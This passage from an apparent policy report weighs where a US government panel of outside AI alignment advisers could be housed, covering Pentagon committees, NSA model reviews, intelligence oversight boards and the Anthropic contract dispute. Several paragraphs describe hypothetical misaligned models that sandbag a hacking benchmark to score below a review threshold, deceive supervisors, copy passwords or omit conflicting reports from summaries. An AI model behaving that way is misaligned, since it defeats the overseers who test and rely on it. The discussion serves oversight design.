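A temporary commission suits a question that the government can answer once, such as how to organize itself, but alignment advice goes out of date as developers replace their models. The NSCAI compared assessing AI at a single moment to trying "to catch lightning in a bottle". It issued recommendations continuously for that reason, but could not continue after October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Schmidt and Bajraktari then started a private think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had no mandate from Congress to receive classified briefings.

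Congress chose to give the NSCAI an end date. It also created the China commission, which is permanent and reports every year. Lawmakers could make an alignment panel permanent too, and give it the features that worked well for the NSCAI, such as its own staff, direct contact with the committees that write defense law, and a practice of supplying draft legislation. They would also need to add a right of access, because the NSCAI could not demand documents or testimony and depended on agencies' willingness to brief it. Agencies had little reason to refuse a commission that wanted them to get more money for AI, but they might be less forthcoming with a panel that asked for the logs of a model that had disobeyed its operators.

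A short commission could still be a useful first step. Congress could give a small group of cleared experts a year to examine the host agencies, settle the rules on conflicts of interest and draft the charter of a permanent panel. That job has a natural end, and the record of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence suggests that temporary commissions are best at drafting.

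## Could it sit in the Defense Department?

The Defense Department is an obvious first candidate to host an alignment panel. Congress has ordered it to form a committee on advanced AI and a team to assess the models it uses, and in 2026 the department set up a new board of outside science advisers. However, the committee and the team consist of officials, and the board started with subjects other than alignment. The department could attach a panel to one of these bodies without much legal difficulty. The harder problem is that the panel would advise an organization that buys AI on a large scale and wants it quickly.

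### A committee of senior officials

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 provides for an AI Futures Steering Committee. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense until April 1, 2026 to establish it. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the head of the department's AI office.

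The committee has six duties. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries may do with advanced AI, and develop ways to defend against it. The last two duties are more relevant to alignment. The committee must analyze how advanced AI would affect the department's own networks and commanders, and it must produce a strategy for adopting such systems that considers "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". Human override concerns loss of control, although the section doesn't use that term or mention alignment.

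Congress set few procedural requirements. The committee must meet at least once every three months and report by January 31, 2027, and Congress wants part of the report to be public. The committee expires on December 31, 2027. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members are also very busy and may send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and postpone the difficult disagreements. But the department has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, so the format can succeed when senior people take an interest.

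There is no public evidence that the Steering Committee has met. Basumallik and colleagues found no sign by June 30 that the department had even established it, and nothing published since then seems to settle the matter. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a staff briefing on the department's plans. The department has no duty to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the silence may mean very little. (A separate government task force on AI did hold its first meeting on October 15, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), but the Director of National Intelligence leads that one.)

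An older Pentagon group's record gives some reason for doubt. The Responsible AI Working Council, the department's main forum for coordinating work on safe and trustworthy AI, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarizes the finding, from an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Officials blamed other priorities. Staff in four parts of the department told the GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped solve. The office in charge of the program had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Steering Committee has a legal deadline and more powerful members, which should help, but those members probably have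 even less time.

### Which models the department must assess

A companion provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires a team of officials to develop a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The head of the AI office leads the team, which was due to be set up by June 1, 2026. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework, and the department has until January 2028 to apply it to every "major" AI system. Basumallik and colleagues note that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so several generations could be replaced before the first assessments are complete.

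The framework must cover performance, testing procedures, security, compliance with ethical principles, and documentation of how developers built each model. Congress left the substance to the team, which could decide to test whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, but the statute does not require this.

The definition of a major system leaves a larger gap. A major system must support military operations or the department's other functions, be connected to an information system whose failure would do serious harm, and have at least 500 users in the department each year. Systems used only for research or testing don't count until the department deploys them for operations. A model that helps 40 specialists plan cyberattacks would therefore be exempt from the mandatory assessment, while a chatbot with thousands of users might not be. Basumallik and colleagues argue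 that the exclusions may cover the department's most consequential and least visible uses of AI.

The number of users is a poor guide to how much damage a misaligned model could do. The team may still decide to apply its framework to small systems, and Congress could ask how it plans to handle them. These systems would also make a sensible first assignment for an outside panel, because there are presumably few of them and no one else has a deadline for examining them.

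### One science board instead of two

Until 2026 the department had two well-known boards of outside technical advisers. The Defense Science Board, about 70 years old, mostly wrote reports on specific military problems. The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, brought in prominent people from business and technology, including Eric Schmidt. On January 29, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a merger of the two, which the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented as a way to end overlapping advice and delay. (The Defense Department has also styled itself the Department of War since 2025.)

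The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board is a FACA committee. Its *Charter*, filed on February 25, allows up to 40 unpaid members and estimates costs at about $7.1 million a year. By its second round of appointments, the board had 33 members, at least eight of them retired military officers. The Department of War announced that the board's first work would concern Kwajalein Atoll, the Reagan missile test site and software delivery. Generative AI is on the board's list of recent topics, which presumably includes studies by its predecessors.

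The board cannot choose its own tasks. Under its charter, it responds to "specific, written tasks" from the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. As is usual under FACA, a federal officer controls the agenda. The under secretary reviews the list of possible members, in consultation with the department's White House liaison, before the Secretary or Deputy Secretary appoints members.

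Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) reports that in January the department reorganized its AI office and other innovation offices to align them more closely under the same under secretary. This made the arrangement more awkward, because the official who helps choose the advisers and their questions also oversees the office that puts AI into use. That official may sincerely want to hear bad news, but an alignment panel should not depend on it.

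Before they merged, the Defense Innovation Board held public meetings, while the Defense Science Board met in private. When Defense One asked which practice the merged board would follow, the Pentagon did not reply. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* announced three days of closed meetings in Huntsville, Alabama, in May. An alignment panel would also need closed meetings, so the secrecy is only a weak objection to using the board as a model, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging the board.

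Creating another board would be easy if the department wanted one. In July, Hegseth named 15 members to a remade Defense Policy Board, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (sUAS News, *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board*, 2026). In September the department added a homeland defense board, chaired by Hegseth (Seck, *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board*, 2026), and in October a committee on troops' health and performance (Kime, *Pentagon creates advisory council on human performance, health*, 2026). A Secretary who chairs a board can make sure that its advice reaches the top of the department, but he is also well placed to steer that advice toward his own views.

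### The Super Intelligence Office

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which would probably deal with an alignment panel most often, is now called the Super Intelligence Office. The change followed President Trump's order in September that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The new name does not refer to any technical advance. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's programs continue and that the change of terms does not alter existing regulations, so its duties under section 1533 presumably carry over.

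The loss of public information matters more. By late November the office's redesigned website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty. Cleared advisers could presumably find out who was in charge, but vacant posts would cause them more trouble, because they would need someone in the office to find the logs and arrange access to the models.

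### Proposals for fiscal 2027

In June 2026, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed giving the AI office a much larger role. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the office. Its staff would review AI developers' safety frameworks, run classified war games and write plans for a crisis involving advanced AI. They would also define tiers of AGI by capabilities such as autonomy and "strategic deception", and assess whether the department should run its own secure project to build AGI.

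The amendment would require the office to set qualification standards that include "artificial intelligence safety and alignment research". Staff would spend at least 90 days on exchange at leading AI laboratories and companies, and every general and admiral would receive some education in alignment and control. These measures would give the department people who could understand a panel's advice, but Harrigan does not propose a panel of outsiders. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

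A Senate bill from October would improve the evidence available to such a panel. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, by Senators Banks and Gillibrand, would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have 72 hours to tell the department about incidents such as the theft of a model. They would have seven days to report vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior, counted from when the company found the problem to be material. Companies would also report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

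Banks emphasizes spies and insider threats, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The bill addresses both concerns, because someone investigating a model's strange action may not know at first whether a person or the model caused it. An outside panel could look across companies for patterns that no single developer would see.

Congress does not seem to have agreed on a final defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no agreed text. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by October 15, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared them in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. According to Basumallik and colleagues, both versions had provisions on autonomous weapons as of July, and the drafts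 also covered AI incident reporting within the department, wider use of AI agents and competition among suppliers. Basumallik and colleagues do not mention an outside panel on alignment in either version.

### The case for this host

The strongest argument for the Defense Department is that it is where the AI is being deployed. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their frontier AI on its classified networks. It had already begun giving a generative AI tool to millions of troops, civilian employees and contractors. Under the need-to-know rule, members of a panel in the same department could receive an assignment and the relevant files without interagency negotiation. They could also talk to the people who use the models, who may notice odd behavior long before formal tests reveal it.

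The department also runs many of the tests, and it may soon have better places to run them. In NSPM-11, the White House asked for a plan to give national security agencies more computing power, including secure facilities for advanced AI and a test range for national security uses. The range could supply the realistic copies of classified systems that alignment researchers now lack, if Congress funds it. The White House told several officials, including the Secretary of Defense, to help with the plan, so the department might not control the range, but it would probably be a major user.

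Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion for the department and the intelligence agencies. A panel as expensive as the new science board would cost less than 0.001 percent of that. More importantly, the department can act on advice by delaying a deployment, changing a contract or paying a developer to fix a fault.

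One former defense official also told Defense One that the armed services do the first round of testing themselves and have a more direct interest in safe AI than any headquarters office, because their own people get hurt when it fails. This argument is persuasive for a drone that crashes or a targeting system that hits the wrong vehicle. It is weaker for a model that performs well for months while it copies passwords or hides its mistakes, since the unit using it would have no injury to report.

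### A customer judging its own purchases

The main argument against housing the body in the Defense Department is that the department would be judging its own purchases. Officials who have announced a deployment to millions of users will not welcome a finding that the model deceives its supervisors. Customers have good reasons to find faults before they pay, and the department rejects equipment fairly often. But its leaders have promised to move quickly, and a finding of misalignment would usually mean delay.

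In a strategy memo on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ranked the danger of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment and wrote that "speed wins". The ranking has some basis, since no frontier model is perfectly aligned and a department that waited for one would deploy nothing while its rivals went ahead. But someone still has to judge when a particular model is too badly aligned for speed to be worth the risk. Outside experts would be well suited to help with that, though they would be advising a department whose leader has already decided that, in general, moving too slowly is the greater danger.

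Congress has asked the department for a more careful judgment in at least one area. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act tells it to create security standards for AI contractors, and to weigh the downsides of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing national security risks. Based on the January memo, Basumallik and colleagues suspect the department will favor speed, and they urge Congress to check that the analysis is rigorous.

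The department has a mixed record with outside advice. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for military AI that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed, but the January 2026 strategy did not mention them, Defense One reports. The department had also cut the headquarters office that oversees the services' testing by about half in May 2025. A former official quoted in the same article thought the department was probably making the cuts "in the dumbest way possible", though the official agreed that the testing process contained waste.

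The new science board's charter also bars it from advising on individual procurements, a rule that keeps members from influencing contracts in which they might have a stake. An alignment panel under the same rule could explain how to detect deception in models generally, but it might not be able to advise the department against buying a particular model. A separate charter could let the panel assess specific models while officials decided what to buy, provided that nobody with a financial interest in a model or its rivals took part.

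### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also required the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. Those terms would let the department use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's rules forbid it. Anthropic disagreed with the department over restrictions on using its Claude models, particularly for surveillance and warfare, and the dispute escalated in February. The department left Anthropic out of the May agreements on classified networks, and in October Vincent described the dispute as ongoing.

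The department has a serious argument for deciding itself how it uses AI. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander should not discover mid-operation that a supplier disapproves. One current official told Defense One that reports had somewhat overstated the disagreement, and that the policy simply means the department, not its suppliers, should decide what counts as lawful use and set the safeguards. Anthropic researchers, however, worried that the department might ask them to alter their tools against the company's guidelines. A developer also knows things about its model that the customer does not, including where it is likely to fail.

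The dispute shows why an alignment panel would have trouble defining alignment, since the developer and the user intended different things. A panel housed with the user would feel some pressure to treat every refusal as a fault and every obedient answer as a success. Its charter should probably separate the question of whether a model reliably follows its rules from the question of who should write them. Alignment researchers can help a great deal with the first question, but the second is mostly a matter for law and politics.

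In June, the White House followed with NSPM-11, which directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The directive also covers subcontractors. The policies address both the controllability of AI systems and a supplier's power to disable them, so a company that kept supplying models it could not control might conceivably fall under the clause. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

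A panel's findings could therefore help end a company's government business. Developers might respond by sharing less, and a panel member who worked for a rival would have a conflict of interest. The clause also applies to intelligence agencies, so housing the panel in one of them would not remove the problem, although it might distance the panel from the Anthropic dispute.

The memorandum does let agency heads grant waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", if they report them to two White House officials within 30 days. A host agency could use such a waiver to let its advisers study the models of a company that had lost its contracts. This would be worth doing, because the advisers would otherwise know only the systems of suppliers in good standing.

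### How to attach outsiders to the Steering Committee

The Secretary could try to put alignment researchers on the AI Futures Steering Committee. Section 1535 lets him add representatives of "innovation centers within the defense innovation ecosystem", and it defines an innovation ecosystem as a regional network that can include companies and universities, so a researcher from a university center might qualify. But an outside member would probably bring the whole Steering Committee under FACA. A few professors would also have little influence among the generals and under secretaries.

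A subcommittee of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board would be more practical. The Deputy Secretary co-chairs the Steering Committee and also has the power to create subcommittees of the board, appoint their members and assign their studies. The process could work as follows:

1. The Deputy Secretary signs a document creating an alignment subcommittee, normally limited to 15 people, and appoints researchers who have or can get clearances.
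2. He assigns it a question from the Steering Committee's own list of duties, such as whether people could reliably override a given class of AI agents.
3. The subcommittee studies the relevant files and models, with a federal officer at each meeting.
4. It reports to the full board, which debates the findings in a closed session if they are classified.
5. The board sends its advice through the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to the Deputy Secretary, who takes it to the Steering Committee.

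The fourth step is the weak point because the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's charter bars subcommittees and their members from reporting directly to the department. The full board expects to meet about four times a year, so a warning about a model already in use could wait for weeks unless the federal officer called an extra meeting. Board members whose expertise is in missiles rather than machine learning could also weaken the advice. A separate FACA committee that reported straight to the Deputy Secretary would avoid both problems, but it would need a new charter and probably mean some months of delay. For a single question, the Steering Committee could instead ask the department to buy a study from JASON.

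None of these arrangements is likely to produce much before the January 2027 report. They could still help during the rest of that year, when the Steering Committee will exist but have no further report to deliver. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee will waste those 11 months, and suggest that Congress use letters, hearings and requests for briefings to keep it working. An outside panel could give Congress something specific to ask about.

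Only Congress could make the connection last. An amendment to section 1535 could require an outside alignment panel, fund a small staff, give members access to incident reports and models with fewer than 500 users, and let the panel send its findings to the defense committees as well as the department. The amendment would also need to extend the Steering Committee or name a successor. The fiscal 2026 act became law on December 18, 2025. If lawmakers wait for the fiscal 2028 act and it follows a similar schedule, the change will become law about two weeks before the Steering Committee expires.

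## Could it sit in the intelligence community?

A panel in the intelligence community could see some of the government's most secret uses of AI and what the United States knows about foreign systems. Three plausible hosts are the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), and a board that advises the President, such as the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. None of them seems to have an outside panel on alignment. In 2026, the White House gave the NSA a central role in judging frontier models and then put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of AI policy. These changes would probably give a panel more influence but less independence.

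### Three possible hosts

The Director of National Intelligence has the widest view of the intelligence community. In NSPM-11, the White House told the director to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI and to help set up exchanges for agencies to share models and data across classified networks. A panel attached to the director's office could compare how one model behaves at several agencies. But it would probably have to borrow computers and engineers, because the office mostly coordinates other people's work. In August 2025, then-director Tulsi Gabbard also announced plans to cut the office's staff by more than 40 percent.

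The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, has far more technical staff. Its AI Security Center is in a part of the agency that works with defense contractors and other companies, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technologists in federal offices. The center helps CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluate models. It also lends expertise to a study of how to deploy leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems, and that study would be an excellent first assignment for an alignment panel.

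However, the center's mission is narrower than alignment. The White House defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which mainly means preventing theft and sabotage. A model that nobody has stolen or altered can still pursue the wrong goal. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, so a panel there would still share some of that department's conflict of interest.

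The law that governs the NSA has long provided for an Emerging Technologies Panel and exempts it from FACA. Adding alignment researchers to that panel might be the fastest way to start, but the agency's director appoints the panel's members and would receive their advice.

The President's Intelligence Advisory Board sits above the agencies. Its origins go back to 1956, and its current powers come mostly from Executive Order 13462, which George W. Bush signed in 2008. The President can appoint up to 16 members, none of whom can be full-time federal employees. They assess the quality of intelligence and the performance of the agencies that produce it, and the agencies must give them the information they need. A smaller group of members, the Intelligence Oversight Board, looks for intelligence activities that may be illegal. The board can therefore examine an agency that has not asked for a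 review, but it cannot order changes.

The current members of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board are poorly suited to advising on alignment. President Trump chose Devin Nunes, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, to lead the board. The members he named in February 2025 included former officials, business people and political aides, but no prominent AI researcher. The board does most of its work in secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has studied AI. It can publish when the President agrees, as it did in 2023 with a declassified review of Section 702, a surveillance law.

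A President could appoint a few alignment researchers to the board or give it a technical subgroup. The subgroup would still need an agency's laboratory, and a mandate limited to intelligence would not cover a model that only the Army uses. Members serve at the President's pleasure, so the board would also change with each President.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Any panel hosted by the NSA would work beside the review system that President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set it up.

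The process starts with a secret benchmark, a standard set of tests for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop it in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The director of the NSA then decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

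The next step is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still under development would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These organizations, which the government and the developer choose together, get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. Their access may come well before public release. The order does not authorize anyone to require a license for a new model.

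An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing because he did not want to endanger the American lead in AI. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but it is a short time to find out whether a model hides its goals, particularly if the testers have never seen it before.

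### What the August framework left out of public view

The order called for a framework setting out the terms of the voluntary step, including confidentiality, security and the protection of trade secrets. On August 3 an official said that the framework was complete, but the White House would not say what it contained or who had seen it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official told Axios that the administration was not obliged to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

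Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would take part in the review.

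The White House had still not published the text by September 9. Companies had sent back changes to a draft, but officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, that the text contained no process for publicly reporting incidents. The sources also did not know who in the government would have access to the models, or exactly how a developer should begin the process. One source summarized the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

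The reported terms leave gaps that matter for alignment. Officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, so the review could miss more capable ones they keep for internal use. The framework also excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. An agency could put such a model on a secret network even though this review never covered it.

### A hacking test does not measure alignment

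The benchmark measures how well a model can hack when it tries, while alignment concerns what the model tries to do. Two models could get the same score even if one reliably obeyed its operators and the other ignored them whenever it was close to finishing a task. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks.

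The score is still useful to alignment researchers, because a misaligned model with strong hacking skills can do more damage and is harder to contain. But a misaligned model that recognizes the test might deliberately underperform (sandbagging) and score below the threshold. An advisory body could check for this by giving the model extra training on similar tasks and seeing whether its score rises more than that training should explain. Without such a check, the NSA director could clear a dangerous model based on a score it had deliberately lowered.

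The review also examines models one at a time. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026), AI governance consultant De Mooy argues that important capabilities increasingly come from groups of interacting models, which share memory, use tools and shape the data that trains their successors. A set of agents could fail together even if each had passed its own test.

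OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists loss-of-control scenarios among the risks federal policy should address, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and progress toward AI that improves itself. The testing methods that NSPM-11 ordered may help with controllability, but officials will write them for the government's own systems, and nobody outside has to check them. An advisory body could review the methods and tell the NSA which models need a closer look despite a low hacking score.

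### What this host could show its advisers

The best argument for placing the body in the intelligence community is access. Suppose a model summarizes secret reports and leaves out those that conflict with its earlier conclusions. The summaries might look excellent to anyone who couldn't read the originals. A panel hosted by the agency using the model could ask to read the originals, while a panel elsewhere might never hear of the model.

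Intelligence on foreign AI would also be valuable. If a foreign laboratory lost control of a system, its government might hide the fact, and American spies could be the first outsiders to find out. Alignment researchers could then judge whether American models were likely to fail in the same way. They could also help analysts tell deliberate sabotage from an ordinary training failure when a foreign model behaved strangely, since non-specialists could easily confuse the two.

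The agencies are used to hearing from cleared outsiders. JASON has done studies for them, and an Intelligence Science Board once advised their leaders on technical questions. That board's 2006 report on interrogation, *Educing Information*, found little scientific research on which methods worked. The report was made public even though this finding was awkward for agencies that were interrogating terrorism suspects at the time.

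After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, President Obama appointed a five-member review group with access to classified material. Its public report made 46 recommendations, including that the government stop storing Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress passed a law to that effect in 2015. This is encouraging for an alignment panel, but the group was temporary and was created because of a scandal. A standing panel would have to criticize its host in quieter times, when the President doesn't need to reassure the public.

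### Secret findings and no appeal

The main drawback of housing the panel in the intelligence community is that the public might never learn what the panel found. Executive Order 14409 does not require the government to report how many models it has reviewed or what it concluded. De Mooy proposes publishing annual unclassified statistics on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and promptly notifying the public whenever a review leads to a restriction. This seems reasonable because such figures would reveal little about how to beat the tests. Export-control rules have similarly set public thresholds for products such as encryption for decades while keeping the methods of assessment classified.

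Critics of the secrecy come from different political camps. In Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Representative Lori Trahan argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". These critics disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so a wish for more or less of it is unlikely to be their only reason for objecting.

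Developers also have no clear way to contest a decision. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the "covered" label, which rests on a test it cannot see. De Mooy wants the government to give developers a written explanation, with secrets removed where necessary, and a right of appeal to another authority. The government could explain its evidence without fully disclosing the tests. Full disclosure would be a mistake because a developer could then train a model to score just below the threshold.

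An advisory body would not make these decisions, but its findings could influence them, and recent events have given companies reason to be nervous. De Mooy notes that over the summer the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. She adds that roughly 100 organizations had received early access without any published criteria. A developer might hesitate to show its worst test results to advisers who work closely with the officials making these decisions. The panel could reduce that fear by letting the developer correct factual errors in a draft and by attaching the developer's reply to the final report.

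### Do the rules on US persons stand in the way?

In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, recommended against placing an AI regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence community because "US Persons rules" would make it difficult to deal with American AI companies. This legal objection takes up one sentence of a footnote and cites no specific rule. It also concerns a regulator with the power to issue licenses, which is very different from an advisory panel.

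The main rules are in Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended. Intelligence agencies may collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. A company incorporated in the United States counts as a US person unless a foreign government directs and controls it, so the rules protect OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the order requires the procedures to allow several kinds of collection, including collection with the consent of the person concerned. A developer that volunteers its model and test results has presumably consented.

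Even with consent, the agency needs an authorized purpose. The order defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign powers, organizations and people, and information about an American model that deceives its American users does not obviously qualify. An agency could more easily justify protecting classified networks or checking a model it planned to use than a general inquiry into the alignment of commercial models.

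Customer data is harder to share. Some of the best evidence of misalignment comes from records of how models behave with real users, many of them Americans who have never agreed to share their conversations with a spy agency. The company's consent would not clearly count as theirs. The Stored Communications Act also restricts what some service providers may give the government, although its application to chatbots is not settled. The Act would constrain a civilian host too. Under either kind of host, the panel could ask the developer to remove identifying details, or to run the analysis and hand over only the results.

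A recent White House directive, NSPM-11, also counts against ControlAI's objection. In it, the White House told the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint exercises in which testers attack a model, research that companies cannot do alone, and help with vetting staff. The White House is unlikely to have ordered this if the rules made cooperation impossible. The objection is therefore weak against a panel that works with companies that volunteer, but fairly strong against one that would demand evidence or search through users' conversations. Companies might still prefer a civilian host for commercial reasons, since foreign customers may not like the NSA examining a product.

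### The intelligence director takes charge of AI policy

On October 4, 2026, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy. Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, kept his intelligence post. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

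The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, and *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that it is concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly.

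The obvious benefit for an alignment panel is influence, because a warning to Clayton would reach someone who can bring several departments together and question a company's chief executive. Gold found that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington so far. Clayton already deals with misbehaving models, so he may well want expert help.

Placing the panel in the intelligence community could greatly reduce its independence. A Director of National Intelligence normally tells policymakers what the evidence shows and leaves the policy to them. Jay Clayton, the current director, now does both jobs, and his new role extends to domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He also runs a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. In an interview that month, he rejected calls for a pause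 in AI development because other countries would continue (NPR, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). If a panel in his office concluded that developers could not control their next models, its report would go to the person managing the accord, who had already argued against a pause, the most drastic remedy. There is no public sign that Clayton has suppressed unwelcome advice, but the panel's design should still guard against that possibility.

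Moving the panel to another office would be of limited help. Michael oversees the Pentagon's AI office and reviews candidates for the department's science board, and Kupor's agency is building the reserve of outside AI experts. Three of the task force's four leaders therefore control a possible host or a source of members for the panel.

A presidential board would not necessarily be more detached. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, presumably the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is close to alignment. Sacks co-chairs the council, and its members, according to Horizon, include the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. They know the industry well, but some of them could lose a great deal of money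 if the report recommended slowing down. The White House could arrange for alignment researchers without such investments to review the draft before it reaches the task force, and it would not need to create a new body to do so.

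## Could it sit with the Energy Department's laboratories?

According to Horizon, the Energy Department's national laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. The department is further from the center of AI policy than the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, since the Energy Secretary is not among the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Two bills in Congress would have the department test frontier models, and one explicitly covers loss of control, but neither would create a panel of outside advisers. A 2025 law limits what the nuclear weapons laboratories may spend on AI, so a panel there would probably need money from other agencies.

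### What the laboratories offer

The department has 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill. Three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency within the department. These three have classified facilities and experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

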